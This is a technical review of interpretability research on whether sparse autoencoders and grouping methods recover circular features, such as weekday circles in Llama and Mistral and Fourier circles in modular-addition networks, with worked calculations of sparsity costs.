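A peak at a cap of four is odd. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so rebuilding four of them exactly takes about 10.5 active atoms. A cap of four leaves one atom per manifold, which isn't enough for capture as the paper defines it, since a point on a circle almost always needs two. The experiment tested only one cap below four, a cap of three, so there is little evidence of a decline on that side. When Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped atoms that are active together, the groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly with caps of about 8 to 16, which fits the estimate of 10.5 atoms better.

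The paper plots the scores for circles separately but doesn't give their values. But we can calculate what the scoring method would give for some simple codes when the circle is present on its own.

| Code for one circle | Atoms | Active at a typical point | Score with two perpendicular atoms | Score with all atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular atoms, weights of either sign | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
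| Four atoms at right angles, non-negative weights | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Eight atoms, two nearest active | 8 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Eight atoms, only the nearest active | 8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The four-atom code scores only 0.50 with two atoms, because each atom covers just one half of an axis. Bhalla and colleagues report scores for up to k + 2 atoms, which is four for a circle, but an SAE that rebuilds every circle with four atoms could still score near 0.50. Their selection rule works on directions and ignores signs. After it has chosen two perpendicular atoms, no variance in the plane is left to explain, so the rule does not favor the two opposite atoms as the next choices. This matters for the benchmark because its SAE has no constant vector, and the few largest of its 512 candidate weights will nearly always be positive.

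Non-negative weights don't explain all of the failure. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 128 manifolds, half of them line segments, using an SAE whose weights could have either sign. They allowed each manifold as many atoms as it has dimensions. The average score was about 0.53, compared with 0.99 for a calculation that used the true subspaces. This average includes the segments, so it doesn't show how well the SAE did on circles. The test was also more crowded, since its manifolds have about 237 dimensions in total and only 128 were available. The 48 manifolds in the first benchmark need only 126, which puts that benchmark just short of superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' criterion.

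Like Engels and colleagues, Fel and colleagues attribute the breakup of circles to the way SAEs count active atoms, because a code that represents one circle faithfully uses two of them. When four manifolds have to share a limited number of active atoms, the one-atom code in the last row of the table is a worthwhile tradeoff, but it breaks up the circle.

### Weekdays and years in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with activation vectors of width 4,096. They ran simple prompts that vary one concept at a time, such as age or temperature. Of the nine concepts they list, only the days of the week form a circle. Years form a helix, and most of the others form something close to a line.

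They first checked that the model uses these shapes. They moved an activation step by step from the average position of one value to that of the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, and tracked the model's next-word probabilities. These changed smoothly, which suggests that the curve matters to the model's behaviour.

They then trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens of text. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

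- the standard SAE penalises the size of the weights;
- TopK caps the number of active atoms for each input;
- BatchTopK caps the average over a batch of inputs;
- JumpReLU sets every weight below a learned threshold to zero;
- Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. The main analysis keeps only SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance, and 16 of the 25 listed SAEs do.

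None of this produced compact capture. As Bhalla and colleagues allowed more atoms for each manifold, the explained variance kept rising until the number of atoms was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime, where they say the number of atoms is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

Non-negative weights could account for a factor of two, since each axis may need an atom for each direction, but not a factor of ten. But the selection rule is the same as in the synthetic test, so it may pass over opposite atoms and make the curve level off later. The published curve also averages over all manifolds and SAE types, so it doesn't show how many atoms the weekday circle takes.

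The activity of individual atoms gives more direct evidence. On the years manifold, most SAEs had some atoms that respond to the decade and others that respond to the last digit. Each last-digit atom becomes active every ten years along the whole helix, so it isn't local there, but it is local on a circle where each position is a last digit. Fu and colleagues found waves of period 10 in language models' number embeddings, so the SAEs may be tiling a Fourier circle that is one component of the helix.

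For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the circle, ran them through each SAE and coloured each point by its most active atom. The coloured regions corresponded to days. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, and standard SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions limit what the SAE can detect.

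Colouring points by their most active atom exaggerates the fragmentation, however. Even the four-atom code would produce four 90° wedges, although two atoms are active almost everywhere. Regions that match single days are still evidence of fragmentation, because four atoms can't give seven days a region each.

### Is the circle still there in the group?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry of the activations, so these results reflect how the SAE organises that geometry rather than a failure to capture circles. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares the atoms to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. On the temperature manifold, for example, one atom responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and only the whole group covers the range.

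The argument is correct, but its standard is easy to meet, because the raw activations also preserve the geometry, as would any other accurate code. Researchers train an SAE to divide activations into parts that a person can understand, and for that purpose how those parts are organised matters most.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with each other by finding the best match between their atoms. The atoms' directions matched poorly, their activity on random text matched slightly better, and their activity on the points of a single manifold matched closely. They conclude that the manifolds are the stable objects and that different SAEs merely divide them in different ways. A circle shows why the directions can vary so much, since rotating the whole dictionary within the circle's plane leaves the loss unchanged. But if two SAEs reconstruct the same weekdays accurately, their codes will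 tend to place the same days close together, whether or not either SAE treats the circle as a unit. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the network has a stable weekday circle, but weaker evidence that SAEs have found it.

For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues picked the three most relevant atoms and projected the raw activations onto the space that those atoms span. The projection showed the continuous shape more faithfully than the SAE's reconstruction from the same atoms. So a few atoms can point in roughly the right directions even when the encoder doesn't use them as a fixed group, which is the gap between the theorem's idealised decoder and a trained encoder. However, finding the three atoms required labelled prompts.

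Fragmentation causes practical problems even if the group preserves the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it explains why researchers often get poor results when they steer a model with a single atom. Suppose a researcher starts at Monday on an ideal weekday circle of radius 1 and adds the direction for Thursday at full strength. The result points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is only 0.45 from the centre. To reach Thursday, the researcher would also have to remove Monday, which requires knowing that the two atoms belong to the same circle.

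The defence of SAEs therefore depends on finding the group without labels. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on 128 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time. The SAE's raw atoms recovered the manifolds with an average score of 0.36. Two methods that group atoms by their activity after training raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When the manifolds tended to appear together, as related concepts do in real text, the two methods' scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59. Jerpelea and Ananthram also report little success with several kinds of grouping they had tried earlier on SAEs trained on vision models, including one based on an Ising model like the one Bhalla and colleagues use. Goodfire also doubts that grouping atoms after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing dictionaries to find manifolds directly.

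## What do dictionary methods find in networks trained on modular addition?

Modular-addition networks have known circles that researchers could use to test dictionary methods, but only three published studies seem to apply such a method, or a close relative, to one of these networks. None checks whether the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) span the planes of the circles.

Two other families of methods, transcoders and parameter decomposition, seem to have no published test on modular addition. A *transcoder* uses a sparse set of atoms to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. *Parameter decomposition*, the subject of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), splits the network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that are meant to add up to the full set of weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

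### Counting features during grokking

The most direct test comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They use SAEs to count features. For each atom they add up its weights over all inputs and divide by the total for the dictionary, which gives the atom's share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If n atoms have equal shares, F = n. Atoms that are rarely active add little to F. In a small network learning addition modulo 53, F fell sharply at about epoch 60, just as the network began to generalise. F also correlated strongly (r = 0.908) with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of a model's complexity. Bereska and colleagues interpret the drop as the network changing from memorised answers to a compact rule.

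But F doesn't identify which features the SAE found. If the network had five circles of equal size, F would be 20 with four atoms per circle, 40 with eight, and 53 with one atom per residue. The drop does show that the SAE's code changed. Their usual SAE has no constant vector in its decoder, so it cannot use two atoms to rebuild a circle centred on zero, though it can use four.

### Directions without sparsity

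The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is related to dictionary methods but doesn't rely on sparse activity. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested it on five transformers that add modulo 113. LIB has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, which is enough for this task because it doesn't require superposition. Each coordinate can be positive or negative.

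The method works backwards from the last layer, in three steps.

1. It finds the principal components of a layer's activations, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance.
2. It measures how much small changes in the layer affect the next layer's features, over all inputs, and rotates the axes to line up with the strongest effects.
3. It drops directions that have no effect and scales the others by the size of their effect.

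Bushnaq and colleagues then checked whether a single Fourier wave explained more than 90% of the variance along each of the ten most important directions in each of three layers, across five networks. Of the 150 directions from each method, 74 passed with LIB and 68 with ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). LIB's lead comes from one network, where 13 of its directions passed, compared with 5 of PCA's. On the other four networks, PCA was slightly ahead, 63 to 61.

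The test does not depend on the wave's phase, so any direction in a circle's plane passes. It shows whether a direction belongs to one frequency, but not whether the method also found the circle's second direction. A pass rate of about half isn't clearly a failure, since Bushnaq and colleagues expected pure frequencies mainly before the attention layer.

LIB kept fewer directions that don't affect the answer than PCA did. In the middle layer, the five networks had 3 such directions under LIB and about 14 under PCA. LIB also needed fewer connections across the attention layer to keep accuracy above 99.9%, but across the multilayer perceptron (MLP) it did so in only three of the five networks. Bushnaq and colleagues then ran a clustering algorithm on the connections, hoping for one group per frequency. After they tuned a setting, this mostly worked on the network they picked as the clearest,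 but they concluded that the method was not reliable.

Whether plain PCA works may depend on the relative sizes of the circles. The two coordinates of a circle have equal variance, so PCA returns them as a neighbouring pair, on arbitrary axes. It can separate two circles only if their sizes differ. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that, in networks that read their input one token at a time, singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, gave consecutive pairs of vectors, one pair per frequency. The networks used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of their weight matrices was always twice the number of frequencies.

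*Grokking on modular addition*, a model card on Hugging Face, reports that when several frequencies had comparable strength, the PCA plot showed no circle, although each frequency on its own gave a clean one. This is one person's account of their own training runs, but we should expect this result from PCA. The card also reports that two runs modulo 113 with identical settings, data and random seed ended up with different frequencies, five in one run and four in the other. A dictionary therefore has to be compared with the planes of the exact network that produced its training data.

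LIB's first step removes all differences in size, so it has to separate the circles by their effect on the next layer. Circles of nearly equal size would explain the one network where PCA did badly and LIB didn't, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't test this.

On language models, LIB's directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's, but in GPT-2 small they included what looks like another sine-cosine pair. Values along the third and fourth directions vary in waves with a token's position in the text.

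### One atom for each neuron

A *crosscoder* is an SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared list of atom weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines how many of a crosscoder's atoms matter to each MLP neuron. An atom's contribution to a neuron's input is the atom's weight multiplied by how strongly its direction feeds that neuron. I use *concentration* to mean the largest contribution's share of the total, with every contribution taken in absolute value.

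High concentration is useful because MLP neurons are non-linear. When several atoms feed a neuron, their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects, so describing the network requires working out the effects of their combinations. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss equal to the average size of all contributions except the largest.

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 atoms and reads the model at 17 points. Without the penalty, the average concentration was 30%. The penalty raised it to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase.

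In a transformer trained on modular addition, reconstruction broke down once concentration passed 60%. According to the paper, this happens because every neuron depends on both the sine and the cosine. Each neuron's input wave has its own phase, and one coordinate is irrelevant to the neuron only if that phase lines up with an axis. Rotating the axes to suit some neurons makes them worse for others.

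This explanation is plausible, but the 60% figure is also consistent with others. Suppose a neuron reads both input numbers at one frequency, with equal strength and the same phase. The table gives the directly calculated average concentration over inputs and phases for three possible codes.

| Atoms that feed the neuron | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of the two embedded points added together | 78% |
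| One atom for a and one for b | 67% |
| Separate cosine and sine atoms for a and for b | about 46% |

With a single sine-cosine pair, concentration could still reach 78%. The second code allows only 67%, even though it doesn't split anything into sine and cosine. So the limit may partly come from each neuron having to combine two numbers, which any network that adds must do somewhere. The experiment also doesn't show whether the crosscoder's atoms lie in the planes of the circles.

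The contrast with TinyStories is also weaker than it looks from the two percentages. At half the penalty strength that gave 92%, the paper replaced the language model's second-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. This recovered only half as much of the model's performance as a reconstruction from an unpenalised crosscoder. A modest rise in reconstruction loss can therefore come with considerably worse model performance.

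### Why sparsity favours a lookup table

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) explains that every key frequency contributes to every answer in modular addition. An SAE therefore can't make its representation sparser by leaving a frequency's circle inactive on some inputs.

Bereska and colleagues found a related effect in transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. When they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, the networks kept about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Further compression ruined performance instead of producing superposition. They think this is probably because these tasks use their features on every input.

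We can work out which code has the lowest sparsity penalty for the embedding of a modular-addition network. Our example is five circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes.

1. Each residue is at distance √5 ≈ 2.24 from the centre, by Pythagoras.
2. As with a single circle, the weights of an exact code must add up to at least this distance.
3. A dictionary with one atom pointing at each residue again reaches the minimum, with a single active atom.
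4. If each atom belongs to only one circle, the code has to cover a distance of 1 in each of the five planes, so the total is at least 5.

| Exact code for five circles, p = 113 | Atoms | Active at a typical residue | Average total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom per residue | 113 | 1 | 2.24 |
| One atom per residue on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Four atoms per circle | 20 | 10 | 6.37 |
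| Two atoms per circle and a constant vector | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

The residue code is the sparsest by both measures, with the fewest active atoms and the lowest total weight. The code closest to the network's own algorithm, which uses two atoms per circle, has the highest total weight. With m circles, one per frequency, the residue code's total weight is √m and the two-atom code's is at least m, so the gap grows with the number of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work found three to eight frequencies in transformers.

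Real embeddings contain some variation outside the main circles, which further helps the residue code. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's strength in a transformer, but only about 75% in networks without attention. One of the transformer's five was frequency 0, which is a constant and not a circle. A code with one atom per residue rebuilds the variation outside the main circles without extra atoms, while a code made of circles has to add more circles or leave that variation out.

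Which code has the lower loss depends on the size of the dictionary. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the lowest total loss is about 0.22 for the full residue code and 0.61 for the code with four atoms per circle (20 in total). If the dictionary is too small to give every residue an atom, each residue without one has a loss of 5, its squared distance from the centre. A pure lookup table therefore needs at least 104 of its 113 atoms to beat the 20-atom code. A mixture of the two codes might have a lower loss than either, but a researcher who wants circles from an SAE should probably start with far fewer atoms than residues, contrary to usual practice.

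Capping the number of active atoms at one forces the dictionary to learn something like the residue code. With a cap of ten, the residue code and the four-atom code both reconstruct the embedding exactly, so without a penalty on the weights they have the same loss.

The argument is clearest for the embedding, where each vector depends on one residue. After the network adds the embeddings of a and b, using one atom for each number gives a total weight of 4.47, compared with an average of at least 6.37 for separate circles. But an ordinary encoder can't produce this code exactly, because the response of a's atom also depends on b. Using one atom for every unordered pair would avoid this problem but require 6,441 atoms.

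These are calculations of which code has the lowest loss, not results from training, but language models provide a similar case. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained an SAE on number tokens from 0 to 500, along with words for numbers, days and months, and found "mod 10 features". These are atoms for numbers with the same last digit, so they are residue atoms for p = 10.

### Is the lookup table a wrong answer?

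A dictionary with one atom per input number rebuilds every vector exactly, and each atom has a clear meaning, such as "the input is 37". It also fits Olah's point that every ray of a multidimensional feature has its own fixed meaning. This description is enough for someone who only wants to know which number the network received.

But the SAE has learned very little, because its dictionary is a copy of the embedding table with every row rescaled to length 1. If a different network had memorised its answers and placed the 113 residues at random points, all at distance √5 from the centre, an SAE would rebuild that embedding with the same number of atoms, the same weights and the same loss. The SAE therefore hasn't detected the circles in the original network.

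As with a single circle, the rotation that performs addition is not visible in the lookup table. In the residue code, adding 1 switches one atom off and another on, and the weights alone don't distinguish this from any other reshuffling of the 113 labels. The circles are still present in the cosine similarities between atoms, which depend only on the difference between the two residues. A Fourier transform of these similarities would give the key frequencies, but so would a Fourier transform of the original embedding.

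Another reason to prefer circles is that they need far fewer connections to the rest of the network. In the transformer modulo 113, 433 neurons each respond mainly to one frequency. When one input number is represented with residue atoms, nearly all 113 atoms affect each neuron, which makes about 49,000 connections. With circle coordinates, each neuron needs only two, for a total of 866. The residue code therefore has sparser activity than the circles but denser connections. LIB and the crosscoder penalty are both designed to make connections sparser, which seems to suit this network better than counting active atoms, though neither method has yet recovered the circles reliably.

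### Neurons as slices of an integral

Even a dictionary that recovered every circle in the embedding might fail on the layer that does the adding. In an online discussion about training SAEs on networks with known structure, one participant doubted that an SAE could capture the hidden layer of the pizza algorithm even in theory. This algorithm needs to get from absolute values to the cosine of s = w(a+b), the angle of the sum. It can do so with the integral

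∫ |cos(s/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos s

taken over a full turn of φ. Each neuron supplies one thin slice of the area. Its phase φ determines where the slice lies, its input is cos(s/2 + φ) times a scale shared by all the neurons, and its output weight is proportional to cos(2φ). Standard neurons replace negative inputs with zero instead of taking the absolute value, but this only halves the total, because the difference cancels over a full turn.

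For 5 + 4 modulo 7, cos s is −0.223 and the exact integral is −0.297. Eight evenly spaced neurons approximate the integral as −0.249, and sixteen as −0.287. The scheme fixes almost everything except the frequencies, the order of the neurons and two scale factors. The objection is that an SAE then has no set of separate directions to discover.

This seems right about the algorithm but too strong about the activations. If the neurons compute absolute values and the shared scale stays fixed, their activations trace a closed curve as s goes around the circle. By direct calculation, 95% of the variance along this curve lies in one plane, where the points form the Fourier circle for a + b. An SAE could capture that plane or cover the curve with atoms for different sums. Either result would describe what the layer represents, but not how the layer computes it. The computation depends on the match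 between each neuron's phase and its output weight, and an SAE trained only on activations isn't given the output weights.

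## Can the pieces be put back together after training?

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has divided a circle among several atoms, a researcher may still recover the circle by grouping the atoms that belong together, based on their directions or the inputs on which they are active. Engels and colleagues used directions and found circles of weekdays, months and years in language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that directions can mislead and that activity is the better guide.

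### Grouping atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues expect an SAE to cover a circle with many atoms, where neighbouring atoms point in similar directions. Their search has three steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between atoms, and form groups by linking the atoms that are most alike.
2. Run the SAE on a large set of activations and rebuild each one from a single group, with every other weight set to zero. Skip activations on which no atom in the group is active.
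3. Project the rebuilt points onto their principal components and look for shapes that can't be split, either by eye or with the separability and ε-mixture indices.

The first step can group dissimilar atoms if a chain of neighbours connects them, so it can group opposite atoms on a circle even though their cosine is −1. The second step removes the other features that a language model adds to the same activation vector.

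Engels and colleagues tried the method on two synthetic circles of radius 1, in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Each data point was equally likely to lie on either circle. They trained an SAE with 64 atoms, and each atom it used lined up almost exactly with one of the two planes. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. When they set the number to two, each group matched one plane, and the rebuilt points almost exactly reproduced both circles.

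This was an easy test. The two circles never appeared in the same data point, so the SAE didn't have to separate a sum. The planes were exactly perpendicular, and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find. The result shows that grouping works once the SAE has placed its atoms in the right planes. In a language model, placing them correctly is the harder part of the problem.

### Weekdays, months and years

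Engels and colleagues used a published SAE with about 25,000 atoms, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They divided the atoms into 1,000 groups by spectral clustering and looked through about 500 of them. Three groups showed circles with their values in the right order: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity, which set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

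They also scored all 1,000 groups with the two indices, averaging each index over four planes, each spanned by two consecutive principal components. They then ranked the groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the ε-mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they instead used the better of each group's ranks on the two indices, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out the three circles by eye, so the ranks show that the indices roughly agree with human judgement, but not that the indices could have found the circles without someone looking at the plots.

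Engels and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, with 65,536 atoms each, on Mistral 7B, a larger model. Spectral clustering was difficult to run on so many atoms, so they linked each atom to the two most similar to it, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 atoms. They inspected about 2,000 of the groups and found only two clear circles, for weekdays and months. Related words lay in sensible places on both circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

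The weekday group still appeared after moderate changes to these settings. The number of links per atom made little difference. A cosine threshold that was too low merged all the atoms into one group, and one that was too high left every atom on its own, but the range between these extremes was fairly wide.

Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or their clustering may be too weak. There may also not be many such features.

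Later work on the same kind of grouping suggests that most groups aren't finely tiled circles. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters the atoms of published GPT-2 and Mistral 7B SAEs and counts how many principal components are needed to hold at least 80% of the variation within each group of more than three atoms. It reports a median of 2.18 atoms per component for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral, and interprets this as one low-dimensional structure spread over several atoms. The 80% cutoff accounts for some of this. By direct calculation, a group whose atoms are all equally similar, with no plane in common, would have between 1.25 and 1.5 atoms per component. Ten atoms spaced evenly around a circle would have 5.

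### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues then tested whether language models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are addition problems modulo 7 and 12, respectively. The table shows how many answers were correct when only days or months counted as possible answers.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
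|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

Llama and Mistral did badly on the same sums written plainly, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Accuracy on weekdays may also depend on details of the set-up. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a slightly different prompt, reports 86% for a Llama model (59% in the table) and 59% for a Mistral model (63% in the table).

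To test whether the circle affects the answer, Engels and colleagues changed the starting day inside the model, without changing the prompt.

1. They took the activations at the starting day's token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these five numbers to the day's ideal point on a circle. They call this map a *circular probe*.
2. They replaced the day's point on the circle with the ideal point for another day.
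3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, because other parts of it might also carry the original day.
4. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A negative difference means that the model now prefers the new answer.

Across 294 weekday changes and 1,584 month changes, moving the point in early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components. That comparison isn't quite even, because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that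 the angle encodes the day.

The circular probe relies on labelled prompts to find the circle's plane. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane from the weekday group of SAE atoms. They still used labels to position the days on a circle within that plane, but they found the plane without labels. The table compares the average logit differences.

| Source of the plane, both from layer 8 | Tested at layer 8 | Tested at layer 6 |
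|---|---|---|
| Principal components and labelled prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Group of SAE atoms | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The SAE plane worked slightly worse than the ordinary probe at its own layer but much better when moved two layers back, where the probe had no useful effect. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. The probe may have fitted peculiarities of layer 8 or of the 49 prompts, which the SAE had less opportunity to learn because it was trained on general text. Because the result covers only one circle in one model, it doesn't show that SAEs recover circles well in general.

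These experiments test whether a model uses the circle, which the statistical test cannot do. The separability and ε-mixture indices depend only on where the points lie, so a circle gets the same score whether or not the model uses it. GPT-2 has a well-ordered, high-ranking weekday circle, but its answers on the weekday task are close to guessing. In Llama and Mistral, moving the point changes the answer.

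However, these interventions don't establish that the circle is irreducible. Each one replaces the cosine and sine together, so it can't show whether the model could use them separately. They also don't show that the model adds by rotating the circle.

### Addition in base 10

Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, doesn't appear to represent the answer as a circle when it first computes it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues on weekdays, months and hours. They found the expected circle at the token for the starting day or month. The model combines this value with the interval at the last token, at layer 18, but the probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

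Feucht and colleagues propose that the model handles "six months after August" as ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. To test this, they searched for small subspaces that hold the result of the addition and copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three tasks. Copying in the other direction, from a months question into an addition prompt, gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

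The model does use Fourier waves to add, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which cluster by period. When they changed these waves directly, they had to use ten times the normal strength, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the sum.

So intervening on the weekday circle can change the starting day even if the model doesn't use the circle to add. Engels and colleagues had found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting what the starting day and the interval could explain. They took it as a sign that the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm. But a late circle would also appear if the model added in base 10 and then converted the result, so finding one doesn't show which method the model uses. Feucht and colleagues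 tested only Llama 3.1, so the question is still open for Mistral.

### Seven days or a continuous week?

Engels and colleagues also looked for positions between the days. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. If the angle represents time continuously, that is a reason to treat the circle as one feature.

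Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Naming an hour moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved a day's point along the circle, the model's prediction of an hour hardly changed. The prediction changed by one or two hours when they moved the point along the part of the difference between late and early times that lies at right angles to the circle.

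They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects later layers. The effect was weakest near the seven days and stronger between them. This fits seven separate states, because earlier work found that models tend to be less sensitive near activations that normally occur. In excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekday activations also gathered in seven clusters, with little between them.

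Bhalla and colleagues had seen next-word probabilities change smoothly as they moved from one day to the next at layer 19. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they intervened near the model's output. If Gupta and colleagues' interpretation is right, the weekday circle resembles a Fourier circle modulo 7 more than a continuous one, and an SAE with one atom per day hasn't lost any intermediate values, though it has still lost the order of the days.

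### Grouping atoms by activity

Bhalla and colleagues object that the atoms of one manifold don't have to point in similar directions. If an SAE captures a circle with two atoms, those atoms may be perpendicular, and if it tiles a manifold, atoms that cover neighbouring regions needn't be similar. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose grouping atoms by when they are active.

Simple counts of joint activity have their own problems. An atom that is active on nearly every input is active together with everything. Two atoms may also coincide because their topics tend to appear together, or because both depend on a third. Bhalla and colleagues try to remove these effects with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. They write sₐ = +1 if atom a is active and −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each pattern of activity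 as

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jₐᵦ sₐ sᵦ + Σ hₐ sₐ )

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms and the second over single atoms. The number hₐ accounts for how often atom a is active overall. The *coupling* Jₐᵦ describes the direct relation between atoms a and b, given the states of all the other atoms. It is zero exactly when a and b are independent given those states.

Couplings between atoms of the same manifold should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by the absolute values of their couplings, because a negative coupling is also evidence that two atoms belong together.

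The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Reduce each SAE code to a list of which atoms are active.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each atom's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero.
3. Apply Louvain clustering, an algorithm that looks for densely connected communities, to the absolute values of the couplings.
4. Keep groups whose codes vary mainly along a few principal components.

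On their synthetic manifolds, this recovered the shapes without labels, even from SAEs that hadn't captured them compactly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took three atoms from each of the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds and compared five measures of similarity, looking for high values within each set of three and low values between sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one atom is active given that another is) separated the sets most clearly. The cosine between atoms and the ordinary correlation between their weights both failed. The fifth measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two atoms are active together with how often they would be if they were independent.

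The test used only nine atoms, and the way they were selected may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select a manifold's atoms with a rule that favours those pointing in new directions. If they chose these nine the same way, the low cosines within each set are partly a result of that choice. Conditional co-activation performed strongly, and it would be zero for atoms that exclude each other, so the atoms in each set must have been active together fairly often. For such atoms, a simple count worked about as well as the full Ising model.

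Bhalla and colleagues then ran the procedure without labels on a Llama SAE with 32,768 atoms. They report groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. Their examples don't include weekdays, the only circle among their nine known manifolds, and they don't say whether the procedure missed them.

They conclude that grouping atoms after training is possible but unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". They say that capture and shattering both produce clear communities of couplings, but dilution does not. They also conclude that SAEs trained on language models are mostly in the dilution regime, so the procedure works worst where researchers most need it. Engels and colleagues had already suggested combining the two kinds of evidence by linking atoms that have either similar directions or similar sets of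 active inputs.

### Both methods on a known circle

Which method should work depends on how the SAE has coded the circle, and we can calculate this for simple codes. If m atoms are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, neighbours have a cosine of cos(360°/m), which is 0.31 for five atoms, exactly 0.5 for six and 0.62 for seven. The threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral therefore connects a ring of seven or more atoms but leaves the atoms in a ring of five or fewer unconnected. Linking each atom to its two nearest neighbours is also just enough to connect an evenly spaced ring. If the atoms are in bunches of three, however, all the links can stay inside the bunches, and the ring splits into separate groups.

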